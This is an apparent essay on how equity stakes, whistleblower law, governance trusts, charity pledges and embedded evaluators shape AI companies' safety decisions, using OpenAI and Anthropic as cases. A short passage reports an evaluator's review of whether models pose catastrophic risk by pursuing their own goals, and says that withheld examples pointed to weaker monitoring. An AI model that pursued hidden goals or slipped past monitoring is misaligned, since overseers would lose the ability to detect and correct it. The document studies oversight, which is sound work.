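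In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising their concerns.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on the main training stage of AI models, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself.

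Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that the researcher complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, but did not call it fake. Researchers saw the hazards and carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

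The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, when Coxon described his finances to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He had left Anthropic after four months, and staff there must stay for six before any of their equity vests, so he gave up all of his. He said he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI.

He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He thought people at Anthropic were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI and China, and that this fear helped them justify pressing on.

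On 9 November Coxon discussed these views with Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University, in front of about 200 people. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that Coxon said the leading companies' financial interest was to go as fast as possible, and that they gave "lip service" to slowing down to keep employees from leaving in large numbers. He accused Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, of saying only what benefits their stock price.

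Coxon still had a stake in OpenAI when he spoke out, so the phrase "gave up his equity", in the headline of Mills's article, is true only of his equity in Anthropic. He wants governments to limit training to 5% of the computing power used for AI, which would probably make OpenAI's shares less valuable, so in this respect he is arguing against his own financial interest. However, OpenAI competes with Anthropic, which he accused at Stanford of leaping straight for self-improving AI, and he could benefit from damage to Anthropic. This seems a poor explanation of his resignation, since his original post condemned both companies.

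### What a forfeited stake shows

A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would be unlikely to make it. The strength of that evidence depends on what the person expected to lose when they made the choice. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is therefore still good evidence of his sincerity, even though he got his equity back. Refusing to sign a similar agreement today would be weaker evidence, because the person would know that OpenAI had backed down once before.

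How much we can learn from a loss also depends on its size relative to the person's wealth. Kokotajlo risked about 85% of his family's wealth. An Anthropic co-founder with a $20 billion stake who gave up $2 million would lose 0.01% of it, and we would learn almost nothing from that.

Coxon's loss is harder to measure. Suppose Anthropic had granted him $4 million in equity, vesting evenly over four years. By staying two more months, he would have received the first eighth, or $500,000. To receive the other $3.5 million, he would have had to stay another three and a half years at a company whose work he thought might kill everyone. The $500,000 is the better measure of what he gave up by leaving in September rather than November. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested, so they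 probably gave up less by leaving.

People also leave unvested equity behind for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer or a dislike of the job. Speaking out also has rewards. Coxon became famous overnight, and Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. Neither could have counted on this, and Coxon told his Stanford audience that he felt he was "still shouting into the wind". But a person who cares more about influence than money might think it reasonable to give up shares for a chance at it.

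Kokotajlo did not yet know what he would say when he risked his equity to keep his right to speak. His choice shows how much he valued that right, but not how likely he thought extinction was.

A sacrifice can prove that someone is sincere without showing that she is right. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees whose honest estimates of the chance of catastrophe average 10%, but ten of them put it above 90%. If only those ten resign, the public will hear ten sincere warnings of near-certain disaster and none of the other 4,990 estimates. It would hear much the same if the true risk were 1%. Ratings shopping selects in the opposite direction, since the issuer of a security picks the most favourable of several honest opinions.

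A resignation is evidence of danger only if people resign more often when the danger is real. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is heading for disaster. If protest resignations are twice as common at such companies as at safe ones, one resignation should raise her estimate to about 18%. A second should raise it further only if the second person reached the same conclusion independently. Colleagues who read the same arguments and talk at lunch may not have reached their conclusions independently.

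The employees who exposed accounting fraud usually knew something outsiders could check, such as a false invoice. Coxon's warning was mainly a forecast, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. Outsiders can judge his argument about competition, and its merit would be the same if he had stayed until November and collected his shares.

Evan Hubinger said publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, but he stayed at Anthropic, which he believed was trying its best. Both men took the possibility of extinction seriously, but they seem to have disagreed about whether working at the company makes things better or worse. A resignation may therefore reflect that judgment more than the person's estimate of the risk. Hubinger's shares may have made staying look like the better choice, but his decision alone is not evidence of this, because someone without shares could have made the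 same one.

### Staff who stayed silent

Kokotajlo and Coxon are known because they spoke out despite a financial incentive to stay quiet. If others stay quiet to protect their equity, their cases are missing from the public record, which then understates equity's influence.

OpenAI's old agreement made such cases especially hard to find, because anyone who signed it also had to conceal it. Even some people who refused remain unknown. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by KKC, a firm that specialises in whistleblower cases, reports that KKC represented anonymous AI employees who broke their agreements or refused their vested equity so they could speak freely. KKC has an interest in publicising such cases, because it represents whistleblowers and wants Congress to pass a new law, but its account fits the finding that more than a third of employees who exposed fraud hid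 their names.

Nobody can use public cases of employees speaking out to calculate how often equity prevents a warning. If five people at an AI company speak out, they may be the only five who were worried, or another 495 may have kept quiet to protect their shares. Counting silent employees would not help either. Some are silent because they see no danger, and others because they like their colleagues, fear losing a visa or think they can do more good by arguing inside the company.

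The fraud studies have a similar gap. Call and colleagues could identify fraud only at firms that someone eventually sued. A firm whose generous options kept everyone quiet until the evidence disappeared would be in their comparison group of apparently honest companies, making the difference in option grants look smaller than it was.

Outsiders often can't tell why a person left. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she considered risky, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies. Her former colleagues may not know why she was dismissed, but they still have to decide whether to raise their own objections.

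### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important one for staff at the leading AI companies. The section bars employers from retaliating against workers who report a legal violation to the government or within the company. But building a dangerous AI system may be legal, and the section does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note that the signers of the 2024 letter criticized whistleblower protections in general for the same gap.

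California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It protects warnings about lawful activities, but only if the danger is catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A warning about human extinction would meet this standard, but an employee who finds that a model helps people break into small companies' computers might struggle to show that the damage would be large enough. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of people who qualify. The law forbids retaliation in general terms and does not mention equity, so an employee who lost shares would have to persuade a court that cancelling them was retaliation.

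The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by protecting current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill is better than SB 53 because it would cover more people and a wider range of warnings. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but neither version had become law by late August.

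In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but find several weaknesses in it. An employee who reports a danger would also have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could point to almost any meeting or memo as proof that it had acted. The bill also leaves out researchers at independent organisations that test a company's models, unless the company employs them or hires them as contractors.

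An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back, along with double back pay, interest and compensation for other losses. She would need to show only that her warning contributed to the retaliation. How much she would recover depends on whether back pay includes equity. Suppose she earns $200,000 in salary and $1.5 million a year in shares, the average equity award at OpenAI in 2025, and wins her case two years after losing her job. Double back pay would be $800,000 if the court counted only her salary and $6.8 million if it also counted the shares. With the smaller sum, she would be worse off than if she had kept quiet and collected $3 million in shares, unless the court compensated her for the shares separately.

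The bill does not settle this question. Gitau and colleagues say that past court decisions on unvested equity conflict. Sayidali and colleagues add that a court might not treat the cancellation of vested equity as retaliation either, or might consider its value too speculative, especially if the company is private. They propose a sentence that would expressly make such cancellation illegal. Anthropic's shares are now easier to value because they have a public price, but valuing OpenAI's remains a problem.

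The bill would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against someone who had already made a protected report. It would not stop a company from asking staff to sign one, so an employee who has not yet spoken out might still believe she would lose everything if she did. The SEC has a stronger rule for reports made to it, and can penalise a company just for imposing an agreement that impedes such reports. In fiscal year 2024 it brought a record number of cases under this rule, and one led to an $18 million penalty.

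The federal bill as written would protect reports made within the company and to regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to the public, so it would not cover Coxon's post or a newspaper interview. Gitau and colleagues want it to also cover public warnings when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent. Until it does, a former employee who warns the public must rely on what her contract allows and on the company's reluctance to look vindictive.

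The bill would give careers some protection by banning employers from blacklisting whistleblowers. The ban would help an employee who could prove that her old company had told others not to hire her. It would do little for someone whom other companies quietly avoided because they expected trouble, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. The right to return to an old job would also be worth little to someone who, like Coxon, left because she thought nobody should be doing it.

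## Ownership and governance arrangements at AI companies

Whistleblower laws protect employees who object to a dangerous model, but the company still decides what to do with the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to change who makes such decisions, or how much the decision-makers stand to gain. They have capped investors' profits, given power to people who own no shares, promised shares to charity and let outside evaluators work inside the company. Each arrangement leaves some people with large financial stakes, and those people can often undo it.

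### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors and offer staff something like start-up shares. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it aimed to put its mission, safe AI that benefits everyone, ahead of investors' returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

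Suppose an investor put in $10 million, so her cap is $1 billion. A cautious strategy has a 90% chance of making her stake worth $1 billion. An aggressive one has a 60% chance of making it worth $2 billion. If either strategy fails, she gets nothing. Without the cap, the aggressive strategy is worth $1.2 billion to her on average and the cautious one $900 million. The cap reduces the aggressive strategy's average value to $600 million, so she should prefer the cautious one.

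The cap has much less effect in a race. In the researcher's example, going fast raised the chance of success from 40% to 60%. After allowing for the risk of catastrophe, an investor whose stake would reach the $1 billion cap if either plan succeeded expects $380 million from the slow plan and $564 million from the fast one. She would choose the fast plan with or without a cap. A cap reduces the incentive to gamble for an enormous payout, but it doesn't reduce the fear of losing to a rival and getting nothing.

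OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025. The company was still losing money, so the cap had never sent any profit to the nonprofit, and there is no public sign that it affected a decision. In May 2025, Altman said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many strong competitors. Competition should have made the cap less restrictive, since a hundredfold return is harder to earn in a crowded market. But it also meant that OpenAI had to raise far more money from investors who could take it elsewhere, and the company dropped the cap once it made fundraising harder.

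### The OpenAI Foundation's shares

In OpenAI's restructuring, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. Investors and staff no longer have a cap on their returns. The foundation appoints the company's directors, and it will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

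The OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee can stop a model's release, but the foundation has a financial reason not to. Under the settlement that allowed OpenAI's restructuring, directors must set aside shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions. But a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost the foundation $13 billion in October 2025, and it had promised to spend its money on curing diseases and protecting against the dangers of AI. A director who ignored shareholders' interests could still see that loss as harming the foundation's mission.

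OpenAI's best-known halt, the pause in training in July 2026, followed a breach that might have led any management to stop, so it is not clear evidence that the committee changes decisions.

### When staff overruled the board

OpenAI directors without equity once made a decision that nearly everyone at the company with equity opposed. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board, whose independent members owned no stake in the company, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

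When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. That gave them a financial reason to want him back, but they were also loyal to him, and the board had failed to explain its decision. The dispute was not about whether to release a dangerous model, so it does not show how staff would react in that case. The directors had full legal authority, but it was of little use once staff were ready to leave. Any board that wants to delay a model faces the same threat if the company's employees own shares whose price the delay would lower.

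### Altman and Brockman

Altman has led OpenAI without owning shares in it, though he has had a small indirect interest through an investment fund. He has also owned stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. When Reddit agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with data, he was one of Reddit's largest shareholders.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, acknowledged in court in May 2026 that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion. He was testifying in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. The evidence included a 2017 diary entry in which Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. The entry shows that he thought about the money, as most people would, but not that the money changed his view of the risk.

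Altman's and Brockman's equity stakes in OpenAI differ by nearly $30 billion, yet both men have supported raising as much money as possible and expanding quickly. Equity may have little effect on leaders' decisions at such a company. Or Altman's influence and reputation may depend on OpenAI's success as much as Brockman's fortune does. Two people are far too few to decide between these explanations, but Altman's record is a reason not to assume that a leader without shares has nothing to gain from the company's success.

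### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic has given most of the power to choose its directors to people who own none of the company. It explained in 2023 that shareholders normally elect and remove directors, that only shareholders can sue them, and that companies often pay them in shares, all of which push a board towards shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders, but this legal form does not make them accountable to the public if they choose not to do so.

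Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect four of the company's seven directors. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, but *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this one as a "purpose trust", which its trustees manage to achieve an aim. The trust shares Anthropic's aim of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and do not share in its profits, as Anthropic emphasised when Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined them in June 2026.

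Anthropic expected the trust to deal with extreme events rather than ordinary business, for example by making sure that the company's leaders carefully test future models for catastrophic risks when they might prefer to be first to market. The researcher's manager faces the same situation. The advantage of the design is that a director whom investors did not elect can support a costly delay without fearing that they will vote him out.

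Anthropic's trustees cannot delay a model release themselves. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If they thought a release reckless, they would have to persuade the directors to stop it or replace them with people who would. This might work for a decision that takes a year, but it would be slow for a model due out next week. The trustees do not own shares, but the directors may, since the group that could sell early when Anthropic went public included directors who were not founders.

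The trustees' knowledge matters as much as their independence. Two of the first five have left. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI do what people intend, and Jason Matheny runs the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Before the share offering, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston said the remaining trustees seemed well suited to judge foreign policy and economic disruption, but less suited to judge the danger of losing control of AI. He added that Bernanke had endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined the trust in October. Mowshowitz still considers it a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

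Trustees without a financial stake have less reason to convince themselves that bad news is wrong. But trustees who can't interpret a test result have to rely on people who can, and at Anthropic most of those people own shares.

The trust also lost its majority on Anthropic's board in May 2026, a month after the company announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. One of those directors, Jay Kreps, resigned, which left three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The trustees had the power to fill his seat, but it was still vacant on 7 October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. For more than four months, then, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties on a board that the trust was supposed to control, unless he had a conflict of interest.

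### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. In 2023 it described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power, because by then the stakes would be higher and the company would have had time to fix mistakes.

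Critics focused on this provision. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The company had not published the terms, and loops found no override in the corporate charter, which suggested that the means of dissolving the trust was in a separate, unpublished agreement. Anthropic had still not disclosed the terms four days before it filed to go public, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

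Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate voting power from financial stakes. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Shares 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
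| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | Has 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If he is right, outside investors can no longer remove the trustees' powers by themselves, which answers part of the earlier criticism. But the founders and employees have more of their wealth at stake than anyone else. They would lose the most from a delay that cut the share price, and they could overrule the disinterested trustees in a dispute over it.

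Many of the same people joined Anthropic because they feared AI, and they might well support the trustees. The provision also protects against a few unaccountable trustees with no money at stake running the company badly. Still, a safeguard against financial bias is weaker if people with a financial interest can disable it. There is no public case of the trustees stopping or delaying anything, or of anyone overruling them. Their only visible effect so far has been on who sits on the board.

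### The founders' vote

The founders' single Class F share decides most questions put to a general vote, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. New share issues cannot dilute it. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms so that a hostile buyer could not replace the board at one meeting.

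The founders' controlling vote protects them from investors who want faster profits. Tallarita warns that investors will press Anthropic to change course after a costly safety decision, but this is less of a concern than at an ordinary company because investors can complain or sell but cannot outvote the founders. The founders still have large financial stakes of their own. Each owned about 240 million shares when the company filed, worth some $28.7 billion at the price on 3 December. Lichtenberg points out that a founder can keep a say over the controlling vote after giving away 98% of his shares. The arrangement could therefore one day give control to people with little money at risk, though for now the seven founders have both the controlling vote and large shareholdings.

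The founders' vote also does not free Anthropic from its payment obligations. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the company has promised to pay about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing power. About $70.7 billion of this is due in the year from 30 September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. Suppliers such as Google and Amazon own shares without general votes, but their contracts set out what happens if payments stop.

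Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, enough to cover the first year's commitments even if revenue covered only its other costs. It could afford a pause of several months, but a pause of several years would be much harder to afford. Even directors with no personal stake in the decision would have to take that into account.

### Shares promised to charity

Some people at Anthropic answer worries about their shares by saying they will give most of them away. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the company's three arrangements for giving shares away. The seven founders have each pledged 80% of their equity. About half of the staff have joined a donation programme in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each one a newer employee pledges. The company has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of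 the total, into its Public Benefit Fund.

| Source of the gift | Value at the $83 offer price | Value at $119.68, the price on 3 December | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | $161 billion | Each founder |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | $29 billion | The employee, unless the pledge is binding |
| Anthropic's match | $46 billion | $67 billion | Anthropic, within the terms of the programme |
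| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $101 billion | Anthropic, which owns the fund |

The figures for employees' pledges and the match are based on estimates by the news site TechCrunch. The rest are based on share counts in company filings and an Associated Press valuation. All of them depend on the share price. If it fell by 10% from its early December level, the charities could expect about $36 billion less.

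The founders' pledges are the largest of these gifts and the least certain. Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force and no fixed dates or recipients. A founder who keeps his pledge will still have about $5.7 billion at the December price, so a 10% fall would cost him more than $570 million of the money he plans to keep. He also can't give most of the shares away yet, because the founders' lock-up can last until November 2027. Until he gives them away, he still owns the whole stake when he makes decisions about model releases.

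### Why a donor still wants the price to rise

Even a binding pledge to charity may not reduce a donor's interest in the share price. An Anthropic employee who has irrevocably pledged half of their equity argued in a public discussion of conflicts of interest that pledged money is still a source of bias, since the donor wants the causes they support to receive as much as possible.

Suppose the researcher with $12 million in shares qualifies for the three-for-one match and pledges half of them. Charities will receive her $6 million and another $18 million from Anthropic. If the price then falls by 10%, she loses $600,000 and the charities lose $2.4 million. Before the pledge, the same fall would have cost her $1.2 million. Write w for the value she puts on a dollar given to charity, compared with a dollar of her own. The pledge has increased her stake in the share price if

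0.6 + 2.4w > 1.2

which is true whenever w is above 0.25. But she gains from making the pledge only if she values $24 million for charity more than $6 million for herself, and that is also true only when w is above 0.25. So, leaving aside taxes and the wish to look generous, everyone who finds the pledge worth making comes out of it with a stronger reason to want a high share price. A one-for-one match gives the same result, with 0.5 in place of 0.25.

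The employee's second point is that one person's shares hardly matter to someone who cares about the causes. Colleagues with similar values have pledged far more, so even without shares the employee would have had almost as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. Staff pledges and the match together come to about $96 billion at the December price. If the employee is right, a person who refuses equity still has an interest in the company's success, as long as she hopes her friends' donations will do a lot of good.

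This kind of stake should not lead a consistent altruist to choose a more dangerous plan. The best global health charities can save a life for about $5,000. If the researcher values a dollar to charity at 25 cents, she values a stranger's life at about $1,250, and one percentage point of extinction risk, or 80 million expected deaths, is as bad to her as losing $100 billion. The $96 billion of staff donations is worth $24 billion to her, so she should give up all of it to avoid a quarter of a percentage point of risk.

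Her beliefs are more vulnerable. Even if she never thinks of the donations as a reason to accept more risk, she may find it a little easier to conclude that the risk is small, or that delay would only help a rival. Brunnermeier and Parker's model would predict this, since the hopeful belief is pleasant and she has little influence on the outcome. A generous motive may even be harder to guard against than greed, because she has no reason to be ashamed of it.

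The employee who made the argument thinks the shares account for only a tiny part of their own bias. They say they do not notice the shares influencing them when they argue for measures that would cost Anthropic money, and that their colleagues, friends and secure, high-status job distort their judgment far more. In the experiments, people failed to correct for stakes they knew about, so not noticing an influence is weak evidence that it is absent. The point about colleagues is harder to dismiss, because in Bénabou's model denial also depends on what everyone else in the group believes, and giving away shares does not change the group.

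### A fund that grows with the company

The Public Benefit Fund dilutes all shareholders slightly but does not otherwise reduce anyone's existing stake. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) presents it as a flexible way to make large gifts to nonprofits or to pay groups of people directly, such as workers whom AI has harmed. The fund's shares cannot pay for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic did not at first disclose who would oversee the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

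The board can add another 2% of the company to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price of $83, which would put the first threshold at $124.50. On 3 December the share price was about 4% below that. Just below the threshold, the fund's shares would be worth about $105 billion. If the board added the full 2% at $124.50, the fund's shares would be worth about $148 billion.

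Anthropic regards this as a merit, because the public's portion grows if the company becomes very powerful. It also gives a director who cares about the fund an unusual incentive. A release that lifted the price by 4% would raise the value of an ordinary shareholder's stake by 4%, but it could increase the fund by more than 45%. A delay that kept the price at $119 would cost the fund the chance of $42 billion in extra shares. The board has discretion over the additions and could make one even if the price stayed at $119, which weakens this incentive. The fund is too new for there to be any evidence that it has influenced a decision.

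### How safety nonprofits acquire an interest

Some of the donations from Anthropic's staff will probably go to organisations that study, criticise or test AI companies. Those organisations will have a financial interest in Anthropic's share price even if they own no shares. Donors can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for later gifts and have no minimum annual payout. A nonprofit may therefore spend years hoping for a grant whose size depends on Anthropic's success.

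Suppose a safety nonprofit expects $10 million a year in donations from Anthropic employees. It is considering a report critical of Anthropic that would reduce the company's share price by 1%. If donations fall in proportion, the nonprofit will lose $100,000 a year, which should not worry it much. But if the report offends the donors, it could lose the whole $10 million. The nonprofit's independence depends less on the share price than on whether its donors tolerate criticism of their employer.

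Donors from Anthropic who fear AI may want the nonprofits they fund to criticize the company, and may think less of one that held back. Some may have given up large salaries elsewhere to make Anthropic more careful. Shared assumptions are probably a greater danger than donors punishing criticism. For instance, donors and nonprofits may both believe, without anyone paying them to, that Anthropic's success is good for safety because it funds safety work. A nonprofit with other donors is better placed to question that belief.

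The trustees have some ties to this network. Neil Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Both organisations could receive donations from people whom Anthropic has made rich, so a trustee who owns no shares can still lead an institution that would benefit from a higher share price.

### Evaluators inside the companies

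In October and November 2026 both companies gave outsiders a closer view of their work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

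OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements add a risk evaluator who is not paid in the company's shares, but they don't change the stakes of the company's own staff. The source of the evaluators' money still matters, as it did when bond issuers began to pay for their own ratings. METR relies on donations and has refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. Goodfire, a start-up that is one of OpenAI's assessors, raised money in 2025 from Anthropic and from Menlo Ventures, which owns a large stake in Anthropic. These investors would profit if OpenAI fell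 behind. This could make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, although a company that hopes to sell its services across the industry also has a reason not to antagonise any developer.

The evaluators depend on the companies mainly for access, as did the stock analysts who wanted to stay on good terms with managers. METR is at Anthropic because the company agreed to have it there, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

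METR still criticised Anthropic in its first major publication after the announcement, a 20 October review of the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This is good evidence that METR will criticise its host in public. But METR agreed that the risk was low, so the review did not test whether Anthropic would hold back a model on METR's advice.

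The same review shows that control over publication can hide unfavorable evidence. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Readers learned this only because METR was free to say that the missing material pointed in a worrying direction, even though it could not show them the material. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay raises another problem, because a warning about a model is most useful before its release. If the evaluators agree to wait until afterwards, they may publish everything and still have no influence on the decision to release the model.

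## Proposals for paying people who judge risk

METR's staff work inside Anthropic without owning its shares, but most of the people who test a new model are employees who receive equity. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 LessWrong post, suggests that AI companies pay cash to the people who judge whether a model is safe, while everyone else could still receive shares. An evaluator who raised the alarm would then no longer lose a large sum if the company acted on her warning.

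In the worked model, the researcher's $12 million in shares made the fast plan worth about $2.2 million more to her than the slow one. If she had the same amount in cash, she would keep it under either plan, and the slow plan would be better for her because she would be more likely to survive. One commenter on the post worried that paying evaluators up front would remove their stake in the future. Cash would remove the small reason for care that her shares gave her, but it would also remove a much larger reason to hurry, and she would still fear for her own life.

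### Whether a costly warning is more credible

Some people want evaluators to own shares because a warning would then cost the evaluators money. If a researcher with $12 million in stock says a release should wait, her managers know she is arguing against her own interests and may take her more seriously than a colleague who owns none.

The same cost gives her a reason not to warn them. The following comparison of two evaluators uses invented figures and assumes that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous.

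| | Evaluator with shares | Evaluator paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models she warns about, out of 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Safe models she warns about, out of 90 | 2 | 9 |
| Share of her warnings that are right | 67% | 47% |
| Share of the models she approves that are dangerous | 6.4% | 2.4% |

The shareholder's warnings are more reliable than those of someone paid in cash, but her approvals are less reliable. A company that releases most of the models it finishes relies on approvals much more often than on warnings, so by this comparison cash is the better form of pay.

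Shares may also help evaluators fit in with their colleagues, who might see a separately paid team as a rival camp and resist it when it asks for an expensive delay. Supporters of cash reply that a company should respond to the estimated risk under rules it wrote beforehand, not to how loyal the evaluator seems. The commenter who raised the objection doubts that companies will have such good rules, but still thinks they should pay evaluators in cash. Some distance from colleagues could also be useful, since in Bénabou's model denial spreads through a group whose members depend on each other's decisions.

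### The cost, and who counts as an evaluator

Suppose Anthropic paid 100 evaluators in cash instead of equity. If each would otherwise have received $1.5 million of equity a year, OpenAI's average in 2025, Anthropic would need $150 million a year. It took in more than that every day in the third quarter of 2026. Another commenter on the 2024 post estimated that mid-level staff at large AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000, about two-thirds of it in equity. At that level, the cost for 100 people would be about $57 million. Shareholders would not lose most of this money, because the company could sell the shares it no longer gave away.

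The evaluators' existing shares are worth more. If each of the 100 held $12 million of stock, buying all of it would cost $1.2 billion, about 1% of what Anthropic expected to keep from its share sales. A company that changed only future pay would leave its most experienced evaluators holding their old shares for years.

Asking safety staff to refuse their shares would cost the company nothing but would cut their pay substantially. One employee who had recently joined Anthropic publicly explained why they planned to accept equity for now despite the conflict of interest, citing donations, family, security and the freedom to choose later work. They also warned that if only safety staff gave up equity, researchers who care about both safety and pay would find other jobs more attractive.

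Deciding who should be on the list is harder. The people who run the tests are easy to identify, but a manager can overrule them, and the chief executive can overrule the manager. Bank regulators have a similar problem with "material risk takers", the staff whose decisions could endanger a bank. British banks identify them partly by role and must also consider the best-paid 0.3% of staff, which would be about 16 people at Anthropic.

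To decide whom to pay in cash, an AI company could list everyone who can approve or block a release or who writes the risk assessment behind it. This list would include the co-founders, whose stakes no company could realistically pay out in cash. Paying all 5,300 employees in cash would avoid having to choose which of them to include, but at $1.5 million each it would cost about $8 billion a year, or 12% of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

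Evaluators also change jobs. Someone who expects to return next year to an engineering post that pays partly in shares still has an interest in the share price, so cash pay would work better with long appointments.

### Stakes that cash leaves in place

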